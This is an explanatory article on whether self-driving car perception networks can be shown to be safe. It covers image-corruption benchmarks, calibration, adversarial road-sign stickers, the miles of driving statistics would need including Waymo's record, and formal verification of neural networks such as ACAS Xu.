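The standard corruption test, ImageNet-C (2019), applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise and blur, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Many networks that did well on clean photographs did badly on it. Recent networks score much higher, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, question what the improvement means. Collections of images from the web contain plenty of blurred and badly compressed pictures, so a network trained on them has already been trained on damage similar to that in the test.

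Researchers invented six image distortions that hardly ever occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs. The networks they tested were much less accurate on these images than on ImageNet-C, and their accuracy varied far more. The best networks still matched or beat the best of 19 people who took the same test in a laboratory. People used to win such comparisons, so this is real progress, but it is weaker evidence about performance on roads, where distortions like mosaics don't occur.

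Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta with nine types of everyday image edit, including brightness changes and JPEG compression, and found them generally not robust. The edits changed the numerical summary that each model makes of an image, which worsened performance on tasks that used the summary, such as classification.

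In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) added glare, fog, motion blur and lens smears to street images and asked five models about the images. Glare reduced accuracy the most overall on questions about objects in the scene. It lowered accuracy from 42.1 to 29.5 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model, and from 50.0 to 45.1 percent for Alpamayo-1.5, which Nvidia designed for driving.

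On questions from the French driving theory test, the same corruptions hardly mattered. Alpamayo scored 45.5 percent on clean images and at least 44.3 percent on damaged ones. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) suggests that this may not be robustness, because vision-language models can produce plausible answers to driving questions from the text alone. For example, they may guess whether a vehicle is moving from the question's mention of which camera recorded it. Fog would barely affect a model that makes little use of the image, just as blank images barely affected the planner in the nuScenes experiment. Mammen and colleagues, however, think that their models did use the damaged images to some extent. Answering questions is also a different task from steering, and Alpamayo's main task is to plan a path.

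### Altered road signs

A person can also deliberately alter a scene to cause an error. Cummings describes a 2017 experiment in which four black and white stickers on a stop sign led a vision algorithm to label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), Willers, Sudholt and colleagues consider changes to the surroundings a more realistic threat than tampering with a camera's data, because the attacker doesn't have to break into the car. Every car that passes an altered sign is also exposed to it.

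The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate altered images that fool the network and train it to label them correctly. It protects best against the kinds of alteration the engineers anticipated, and other researchers broke several rival defences soon after publication. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) add that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Their opening example is still a stop sign missed because of an altered patch. But the 2017 result concerns one algorithm of its time and does not show whether a whole car would drive through the junction. The car might have a detailed map that marks the sign.

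### Why networks fail this way

During training, a network can lower its loss by using anything that tends to accompany a label, like the snow behind the bears. Abrecht and colleagues mention a network that detected a person after researchers pasted a guitar onto a picture of a monkey. Presumably the guitars in its training photographs usually appeared with people. Pose can also accompany a label, since most photographs of buses show them upright.

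Rare cases also carry little weight. Training usually minimises the average loss,

L = (1/N) × Σ loss on image i

in which every image counts equally. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 training images show a motorcycle lying in the road, and that the network gets them badly wrong, with a loss of 5 on each. Together they add 0.0005 to the average. Reducing the loss on every other image by just 0.001 would lower the average by twice as much. The usual loss function also ignores consequences, as Abrecht and colleagues point out: it treats mistaking a person for road surface no differently from mistaking a bus for a truck. Engineers can give the dangerous cases more weight or collect more of them, but this may make the network worse at the common ones, and they have to know about the cases first.

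### When confidence misleads

A car that slows down when its network is uncertain is only safer if the network's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. Most classifiers calculate confidence with a formula called softmax, which turns the raw score z for each label into a share of the total:

confidence in label i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

The shares always add up to 1, so the network must divide all its confidence among the labels it was trained on, even when the object is none of them. In many networks, the raw scores can also keep growing as an input moves further from the training data. With two labels, scores of 2 and 1 give a confidence of 73 percent. Multiplying both scores by five raises the confidence to 99.3 percent, although the network has no more information about the object. Willers and colleagues cite a proof that networks built from a very common type of unit can assign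 almost complete confidence to inputs far from anything in their training data.

Model calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the network is right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort a network's answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence. In each bin they take the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy, and then they average the differences, weighted by the number of answers:

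ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A hypothetical network gives 100 answers on clear days and 100 in fog, each with a confidence of either 95 or 60 percent.

| Weather | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 80 | 76 (95%) | 0 points |
| Clear | 60% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 0 points |
| Fog | 95% | 60 | 45 (75%) | 20 points |
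| Fog | 60% | 40 | 20 (50%) | 10 points |

On clear days the ECE is zero. In fog it is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 points, and a quarter of the network's highest-confidence answers are wrong. But if only 100 of the 10,000 images in the test set are foggy, the ECE for the whole set is 0.16 points, and the network looks almost perfectly calibrated.

Mammen and colleagues found the same kind of deterioration in real models. Qwen3.5-9B already had an expected calibration error of 49.5 points on clean street scenes, and glare raised it to 63.4 as accuracy fell without a matching drop in confidence.

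A low ECE isn't enough either. A network that gives every answer 50 percent confidence and is right half the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. Similarly, DriveFusionQA, a model adapted for driving questions, had the lowest ECE of the five models on the driving theory test, but an uncertainty score computed from the model separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

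Engineers can recalibrate a network by adjusting its confidence to match its accuracy on fresh data. This may not be enough, as Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) explain in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, because a network's direct confidence outputs mostly capture uncertainty from noise in the input, such as blur. To estimate uncertainty from a lack of relevant training data, engineers can train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a warning. But calibration gets worse on unfamiliar inputs, as Abrecht and colleagues note, and networks' uncertainty estimates have the same trouble with such inputs as their other outputs.

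Researchers are still looking for better ways to catch an image classifier's confident mistakes under distribution shift (*A Canary in the Neural Mine*, 2026). In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann and Holzbach (2026) use a separate monitor to reject suspect images. This raised the share of people that a detector found in the remaining images from 64.3 to 84.5 percent, though the detector still missed about one person in six.

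### The engineers' list of concerns

Car makers already had safety standards for software, but according to an analysis that Mohseni and colleagues cite, about 40 percent of the software safety methods in the automotive standard don't apply to machine learning. Willers and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch listed nine concerns specific to deep learning in perception and matched each with possible remedies. The table gives a main remedy for each concern, with limits taken from their paper and from Abrecht and colleagues, also at Bosch, who extended the list.

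| Concern | Proposed remedy | Limit of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The data don't represent the real world | Plan data collection around weather, road types and objects | Nobody can specify every detail that affects the pixels |
| The world changes after training | Keep retraining and updating the cars | Every new version needs validation |
| Nobody can follow how the network reaches its output | Highlight the parts of the image that influenced it | The highlighting method needs evidence of its own |
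| Behaviour in rare, dangerous situations is unknown | Combine targeted tests with random road testing | Meeting them all by chance would take impossibly many hours |
| Confidence is unreliable | Recalibrate, or use methods that estimate uncertainty | The estimates get worse on unfamiliar inputs |
| Small changes to the input cause large errors | Train and test on altered inputs | This mainly covers changes that engineers anticipated |
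| Test data are too similar to training data | Record them on different days and in different places | Repeated use of a test set still leaks information |
| Labels contain errors | Set strict labelling rules and check the results | Perfect labels are out of reach |
| Scores ignore safety | Count the misses that matter for safety | Often no calculation gives the score that is safe enough |

Abrecht and colleagues expanded the nine concerns to fourteen and grouped them by source: the open world, the data, the network and the evaluation. One new concern is that the data used in development may not match the data in the finished car, which might have a different camera. Another is the gap between what engineers want, what they write down and what the network ends up doing. As an example of how the world changes, they point out that many older data sets contain no electric scooters, so a detector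 trained on them would generally label the rider a pedestrian, although a scooter moves much faster.

An inspector can use the list to decide what to ask. But Willers and colleagues admit that nobody has settled when a concern has been dealt with well enough, so a company could apply every remedy in the table and still not know how much risk remained.

### Does a missed object become a crash?

Nearly all of these experiments test a network on its own, usually one image at a time. Engineers can fairly reply that a car is much more than a single network.

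An error may not matter. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car that is travelling at 30 km/h and fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. If the pedestrian is closer, tracking software keeps a record of where the car last detected her, and it is built on the assumption that people don't vanish within a few milliseconds.

The car may also have lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves. Combining their data with the cameras' images, known as sensor fusion, is a strong defence against many of the failures above. A motorcycle on its side may confuse an image classifier, but it still reflects laser light, and the car doesn't need to identify an obstacle to avoid it. If the sensors disagree, the car can slow down.

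*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) quantifies the tracking part of this reply for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. In this scenario, missing the vehicle in up to eight consecutive images is harmless. After a ninth consecutive miss, the tracker loses the vehicle, and five more misses lead to a crash.

Fourteen misses in a row would be almost impossible if each were independent, but errors on successive images of the same object tend to be correlated. Tracking also needs some detections to work. *When Every Millisecond Counts* (2025) reports a case in which a system for spotting dangerous traffic failed because its detector missed a small, blurred object in earlier images. The detector found the object when it was very close, but the system scored it only 0.56 because there were no earlier detections.

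Fusion has limits too. Lidar can detect a stop sign, but it can't easily correct a camera that misreads the sign. Fusion may also depend on the confidence scores discussed above. Suppose a camera network is 99 percent confident that the road is clear, while lidar gives an 80 percent chance that someone is there. If the software starts from even odds and treats the sensors as independent, it multiplies odds of 1 to 99 by odds of 4 to 1 and gets about a 4 percent chance of a pedestrian. If the camera network had been only 60 percent confident, the result would have been 73 percent. An overconfident network can therefore cancel out a correct reading from another sensor. Engineers can avoid this by making the car brake whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, but this causes more false alarms.

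The best test of the reply would give a complete car the same unfamiliar inputs and count the crashes. *FuzzRisk* (2024) comes close, in simulation. It tested an automated parking system on a scene with a cow that the object detector missed. The basic car would have hit the cow. Adding a monitor that compares the detector's output with a separate depth-based estimate made the car slow down and avoid it.

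This result supports both sides. A detector's failure on an unfamiliar object led to a crash in a complete simulated system, and a second source of information prevented it. But this was a single demonstration at parking speed, and it doesn't measure how often the monitor would miss a cow or stop when nothing is there. The 2018 Uber crash also shows that detecting someone repeatedly doesn't guarantee braking in time. A company that relies on the reply still has to show that its own sensors, tracker and braking catch the errors its network makes.

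## Statistical theory: how many miles would prove reliability

The most direct way to find out whether a self-driving car is safe is to let it drive and count its failures. This tests the sensors, tracker, planner and brakes together, and nobody has to work out which of the network's errors matter. But serious crashes are rare even among human drivers, so a car must drive an enormous distance before anyone can show that it has fewer.

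### A test without failures

Suppose that a car fails r times per mile on average, and that its failures come independently and at a steady rate. The number of failures in N miles then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events:

P(k failures in N miles) = e^(−rN) × (rN)^k / k!

With k = 0, the chance of no failures at all is e^(−rN), which shrinks as the distance grows. A tester chooses a rate r that would be just too high and drives until a car that bad would very probably have failed. If the tester wants confidence C, such a car may have at most a 1 − C chance of a clean run. Setting e^(−rN) equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives the length of the test:

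N = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95 percent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the car must drive about three times the average distance between failures, at the failure rate being tested, without failing once.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied this to road deaths. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles in six years.

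Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95 percent confidence level means a car with a higher death rate than the limit would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that a car that has passed is 95 percent likely to be as safe as human drivers, because that probability also depends on how likely the car was to be that safe before the test.

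Even a car that is safer than human drivers can fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A car with half the death rate of human drivers has only a 22 percent chance of passing, and one with a tenth of their rate has a 74 percent chance.

### When someone dies during the test

A test in which someone dies can still support the claim, but it has to cover more miles. If there are k deaths, the tester adds up the Poisson probabilities of 0 through k deaths and finds the distance at which the sum falls to 5 percent.

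| Deaths during the test | Miles needed at 95% confidence | Deaths expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 3.0 |
| 1 | 435 million | 4.7 |
| 2 | 578 million | 6.3 |
| 3 | 711 million | 7.8 |

The tester has to choose a row of the table before the test begins. Zhao and colleagues imagine a company that has a death during its test, blames bad luck and asks to keep driving until the results meet the standard again. If the company may extend the test after each of the first three deaths, moving down one row each time, a car exactly as deadly as human drivers will pass about 11 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

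All these figures concern the claim that a car is no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is better by a particular margin takes far longer. For a human rate H and a lower rate λ for the car, Kalra and Paddock use

N = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The constant 1.645 sets 95 percent confidence, and 0.842 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For a car with a death rate 20 percent below the human one, N is more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the hundred cars. Over that distance human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the car about 99. Over a much shorter distance, chance can easily hide a 20 percent difference. Accepting a 50 percent chance of detection reduces the distance to 5 billion miles. Detecting a 5 percent improvement with an 80 percent chance would take 215 billion miles.

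Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats the human death rate as a known constant. The rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer. If a fleet takes decades to match the human rate, that rate may have changed by then.

### Why evidence on injuries comes first

More common failures take fewer miles to test. Waymo's human baseline is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a test with no such crashes would need 3 / 0.21, or about 14 million miles, a nineteenth of the distance for deaths. Waymo's own figures imply about three such crashes so far, which would raise the requirement to about 37 million miles. The company passed that distance long ago, so it can already report a statistically significant reduction in serious-injury crashes, while a similar claim about deaths may be years away.

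Some engineers would go further and count all crashes. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list discussion of the RAND study, Bishop (2016) pointed out that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, which stop many crashes from becoming fatal. By his reading of RAND's graph, about a million miles would show that a driverless car crashes no more often than a human-driven one, and a hundred cars could cover that in a year at 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied that the cars would have to encounter the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

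Bishop's proposal also depends on the ratio of crashes to deaths staying roughly the same. In RAND's figures, human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. A driverless car that almost never scrapes a bumper but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian would have far fewer crashes per death, and seat belts don't protect pedestrians. Counting crashes is a sensible early check, but it is a poor substitute for counting deaths once the fleet is large enough to do so. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category to avoid a similar mistake, because a technology that killed people but seldom injured them seriously would otherwise look safe.

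### Deaths in crashes that involved Waymo's cars

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, with no human driver in the vehicle. That is less than 4 million short of RAND's 275 million, and the company drives millions of miles a week. Yet Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report deaths separately.

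RAND's number applies only if nobody dies, but at least three people have died in crashes involving a Waymo car. The earliest of these crashes, a collision in San Francisco between at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo, killed one person, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where an oncoming car hit him and drove off. His is the only death mentioned in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a local news report on federal crash records from June 2025 to May 2026. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

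The Dallas death came after the June mileage count, which doesn't include Dallas. That leaves at least two deaths in 271.3 million miles. With two deaths, the table puts the distance needed for 95 percent confidence at 578 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo's mileage would have fallen just short. A fleet exactly as deadly as the national average would have about three deaths over that distance, and would have two or fewer 43 percent of the time. So the record so far can't distinguish a fleet much safer than human drivers from one that is no safer.

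The national average is also the wrong comparison. It covers every kind of road and includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile, while Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from five urban areas. Waymo advises against using national averages because crash rates vary widely by location. Its human baseline for serious-injury crashes is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so the same test, with no such crashes, takes 30 million miles in Phoenix and less than 8 million in San Francisco. Where the local death rate is below the national one, the test for deaths will need more miles than RAND's.

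RAND also counts deaths, whereas a fleet's record counts crashes involving its cars. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, killing one person, there is one death in 200 miles, but each car has had one fatal crash in 100 miles. The San Francisco collision killed one person but counts as a fatal crash for each of at least six vehicles, including the Waymo. Comparing Waymo's fatal crash rate with the human death rate therefore makes Waymo look worse than it is. A fair test would compare it with the rate at which human-driven vehicles are involved in fatal crashes in the same areas. Waymo has published baselines of that kind and says it will use them when it has driven enough miles.

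None of the three deaths appears to have been Waymo's fault, but the human figures also include many drivers who were not at fault. A fair comparison that excludes Waymo's blameless crashes must exclude the human ones too. With fewer crashes to count on both sides, the test would take more miles.

RAND's main conclusion, that it is impossible to drive enough miles before release, also holds up better than Waymo's mileage might suggest. Waymo gathered most of its miles while carrying passengers, which exposed other road users to the risk while the evidence about it was still being collected. Kalra and Paddock, who wrote the RAND report, expected something like this and recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators would revise as results arrived.

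### Ultra-reliable software

Computer scientists faced this problem long before driverless cars. Two classic papers from 1993, one by Ricky Butler and George Finelli and the other by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argue that some systems need to be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could show that they are. Critical aircraft systems, for example, are commonly required to have no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the formula above, showing this would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying around the clock.

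Cars also need more test miles as their safety targets become more ambitious. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues suggest that developers may aim for one death per 10 billion miles, about a hundred times better than human drivers. Testing that claim would take 30 billion miles without a death.

A long record without failures also predicts less than people tend to expect. If every failure rate seems equally plausible before testing, then after N miles without a failure, the chance of another M miles without one is N / (N + M). A car that has driven a million miles without a failure has an even chance of driving the next million without one, and about a 1 percent chance of driving the next hundred million. To be confident that a car will drive much farther than it already has without a failure, engineers need evidence from outside the test.

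### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

Bayesian statistics lets engineers state how probable they think each failure rate is before the test, then use the results to revise those probabilities. But few people could honestly give a probability for every possible rate, and when failures are rare, the details they make up can determine the conclusion.

Zhao and colleagues' method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for much less. The engineers state one goal g, such as a death rate a hundred times lower than the human one, and how confident they are that the car already meets it. The method then considers every set of beliefs that fits this statement and uses the one that is least favourable to the car. After a clean test, the least favourable case is that a good car only just meets the goal and a bad car is only just worse than the limit r, because those two are the hardest to tell apart.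 The result is simple when written as odds:

odds after the test = odds before × e^((r − g)N)

Suppose the makers of a farm vehicle that works in a fenced field want to claim that it fails at most once per 1,000 miles. Their goal was one failure per 10,000 miles, and before testing they are 90 percent sure they met it, or odds of 9 to 1. The vehicle then drives 830 miles without failing. The chance of this is 92 percent if the vehicle just meets the goal and 43.6 percent if it is just worse than the claimed limit. The first chance is 2.11 times the second, so the odds rise to 19 to 1, or 95 percent confidence. Without prior evidence, reaching the same confidence would take 3,000 miles without a failure.

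The next table applies this to deaths. The claim is that a car is no deadlier than human drivers, and the goal is for it to be a hundred times safer. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10 and 90 percent, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Confidence before the test that the car meets the goal | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
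| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows that the reduction in test miles comes from prior confidence. Somebody who is already 95 percent sure that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers doesn't need a test to be 95 percent sure that it is no worse. The reduction is justified only if the prior confidence is. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to shorten road testing, concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify driving fewer miles. That seems right, since other evidence has to make up for the missing miles.

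Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence in a car's safety on the record of similar safety systems. A car might carry a simple system, without any machine learning, that can stop the car. Engineers can verify such a system by established methods, then look up how many similar systems, verified in the same way, turned out to be free of serious faults. That history may exist for a nuclear plant's shutdown system. For a driverless car, 90 percent confidence in a hundredfold improvement is a very strong belief to hold before any road test, and it's hard to see what record would support it today.

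Deaths also sharply increase the number of miles the method requires. With two deaths, as in Waymo's record, and the 90 percent starting point, the formula for tests with failures gives about 3 billion miles for parity with human drivers, compared with 578 million in the classical test. The least favourable belief now puts the whole 90 percent on a nearly perfect car, which would hardly ever have a fatal crash, so each death counts heavily against it. Although the method is conservative, its result depends on an assumed limit on how good a car could be, which nobody can measure. Zhao and colleagues set the limit at one death in a million billion miles. With a limit of one in a trillion, the requirement would be 1.8 billion miles.

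### The miles have to resemble each other

Every calculation so far treats all miles as roughly alike. Zhao and colleagues accept that this isn't strictly true, but consider it a reasonable approximation for a finished car on roads that don't change.

A failure rate is an average over conditions. Suppose a company tests its cars in cities without snow and then moves to one where 2 percent of the miles are snowy. If the cars are a hundred times as deadly on snow as human drivers are on an average mile, snow alone makes them at least twice as deadly as human drivers overall, and no number of miles without snow would have revealed this. Waymo says the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so its mileage contains almost no evidence about whether its cars are safe in snow.

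Independence between miles also matters, because cars with the same software share its faults. A million miles driven by a thousand cars on similar streets in similar weather may provide less information than a million miles spread over different places and seasons. If a shared fault appears only during a city-wide power cut, for example, the fleet may drive for years without a crash and then have several in one evening. The average crash rate could be the same as if those crashes had been spread over time, but the crash-free years would have made the fleet look safer than it was.

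### Every update changes the car

The software also changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only if the engineers test the same version of the software. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, takes an insurer's perspective and treats each release as an abrupt change in risk. Waymo's total mileage is large, but an insurer who divides it by city, period and software version has few miles in each group.

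The strict view is nearly impossible to satisfy for deaths. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about 4 million a week. At that pace, one software version would have to run unchanged for well over a year to cover 275 million miles. A clean test for serious injuries would take about a month, which is conceivable.

Waymo responds by pooling data from all its versions. It points out that researchers do the same with other safety technology, for example when they combine data on several manufacturers' emergency braking systems to estimate the overall benefit. Waymo uses the pooled figures to assess how its cars have performed so far, and relies on other evidence to judge whether the next version is safe before releasing it. This is a fair defence of the pooled figures, but in making it Waymo concedes that they don't establish the safety of any particular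 version.

Jang proposes a compromise in which each city, each version and each combination of the two has its own effect on the crash rate, but the model pulls the estimates towards the overall average when data are scarce. In a trial on 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles, a city's own record received between 12 and 46 percent of the weight in its estimate. Insurers have long used this approach, which makes good use of thin data. But the model assumes that versions differ by moderate amounts, so it gives a disastrous update a low probability. Jang tightened this assumption because a looser one gave forecasts for new cities that spanned several orders of magnitude.

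Zhao and colleagues use the conservative method to calculate how many further miles an update requires. If the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles, enough to show parity with human drivers from the 90 percent starting point, the number depends on how sure the engineers are that the new version is no worse.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
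|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

One percent of doubt adds 19 million miles to the testing required. At 80 percent confidence, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, because the engineers' strong belief was about the old version and only part of it carries over. Further miles without failure on the old version eventually make matters worse, because they suggest that it was exceptionally good, which makes it more likely that the new one is inferior.

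A company could avoid much of this by keeping part of the car unchanged. If a simple safety system catches most of the network's dangerous errors and never changes, the car's overall failure rate may stay fairly constant while the network develops. Zhao and colleagues call this only a first approximation, because a retrained network makes different errors, which the safety system may not catch as well. They also warn against relying on a falling trend in disengagements (when a human test driver takes over), which helps a company plan development but isn't a sound basis for a safety claim.

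### Many hazards, each of them rare

Companies improve their cars by finding failures and fixing them. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that progress can stall when most of the remaining danger comes from many hazards that are each very rare.

The same amount of testing can make one car much safer and barely improve another, even if both start with the same failure rate. For example, two hypothetical cars each have one dangerous failure per million miles. The first has 10 hazards and meets each one every 10 million miles on average. The second has 100,000 hazards and meets each one every 100 billion miles. After 100 million miles, each car has failed about 100 times, and its engineers then fix every hazard it met. The first car has met each of its hazards about ten times, so the fixes remove almost all the danger. The second has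 met about 100 different hazards once each, so the fixes remove only about 0.1% of the danger.

A test without failures puts an upper bound on the total failure rate, including failures from hazards nobody has thought of, as long as the test miles resemble the later ones. This bound still holds when a car has a long tail of rare failures, even though fixing them one at a time doesn't work. Engineers can also use the failure log to help judge whether their car has such a tail. If most of the logged failures are the first of their kind, many more kinds are probably still to come.

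Waymo replies that at its scale many difficult situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, happen regularly, and that its crash rates would be much higher if its cars couldn't handle them. This argument is convincing for hazards that a fleet meets every week, but less convincing for those that come up once in a billion miles, most of which the fleet has not met yet.

Engineers can also give the car a general response, such as slowing down or stopping, that doesn't require it to recognise the hazard. This probably covers a large part of the tail, but stopping can itself create a hazard. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a rainy morning near the Golden Gate Bridge when a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't qualified to use. Unable to continue, it stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres beyond an entrance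 ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got past. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV tried to drive around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

Nobody would have put that sequence on a test plan, though engineers can search for unusual combinations much faster in simulation. The crash might not appear in the mileage statistics either, because the other two vehicles hit each other. To match police data, Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts only crashes in which something touched its car.

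## Mathematical proofs and runtime monitors

However far a fleet drives, it meets only a sample of the situations it could meet. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. For a neural network f, the claim to prove has the form

for every input x in X, the output f(x) is in Y

where X is a stated region of inputs and Y is the set of outputs that the engineers accept. A program called a verifier tries to settle the claim. It ends with a proof or with a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside Y), unless it runs out of time first.

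### How a verifier works

Most verifiers handle networks built from ReLU neurons. Such a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their method on a network with two of them, much like this one:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), output = h₁ + h₂

Suppose that x can be anything from −1 to 1, and that engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Interval bounds, the method that needs the least computation, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that the output lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The output never actually exceeds 1, because h₁ reaches 1 only when x is 1 and h₂ only when x is −1. The method misses this because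 it treats the two neurons as independent.

Depth makes the problem worse. If the network doubles its output and subtracts 1, the result lies between −1 and 1 again and can feed a second pair of neurons, then a third. The true result never exceeds 1, however many pairs there are, but interval bounds put the maximum at 3 after one pair, 7 after two and 2,047 after ten.

An exact method splits the problem into cases. When x is positive, the second neuron outputs zero and the output is x, which is at most 1. When x is negative, the first neuron outputs zero and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. Together the two cases prove the claim. But every neuron can be on or off, so n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, and 300 neurons up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network, and most computer scientists doubt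 that one exists.

Verifiers can often avoid checking most of the cases. If the bounds show that a neuron stays on throughout the region, the verifier doesn't need to split on it. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 percent of the neurons settled all the others. The best current tools use tighter bounds that account for how each neuron depends on the input, and split only where those bounds are still too loose.

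### ACAS Xu

The field's founding example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first built it as a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They then found that 45 small neural networks could replace the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

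Engineers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no finite number of tests can rule out a wrong advisory between the tested points. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties instead. For 42 of the networks, they proved that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. Proving another property, about a distant and much slower aircraft, took about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four.

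One property was false for 35 networks. It stated that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and slow. This behaviour turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. A counterexample shows only that a network violates a property, and a person has to decide which of them is wrong. Katz and colleagues also point out that their program used rounded arithmetic, so even its proofs could contain errors.

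### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of about two minutes for each. The table gives the winning tool's results on four of the benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
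|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | Rules about advisories | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to an image don't change the label | None proved, 36 refuted, 9 unsettled |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements don't change the label | 93 proved, 6 refuted, 1 unsettled |
| VGG16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels don't change the label | All 18 proved |

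The number of parameters doesn't decide the outcome by itself, since the tool proved every property of the largest network and none of the traffic sign properties. In 36 of the 45 traffic sign cases, it disproved the property by finding a slightly altered picture of a road sign that changed the network's answer, although the best of these networks had scored 96 percent on German test images. On a simplified object detector that takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels, the tool proved 66 of 72 properties. These proportions don't measure how verifiable networks are in general, because the people who propose the problems choose the networks, the size of the changes and the time limits.

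Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. One such network labelled 83.5 percent of a set of small photographs correctly. A verifier could prove that the network would still label 66.0 percent correctly after any change to the pixels of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. Another network, trained for changes of up to 8/255, or about 3 percent, labelled 57.2 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove that it would still label 35.5 percent correctly after any such change.

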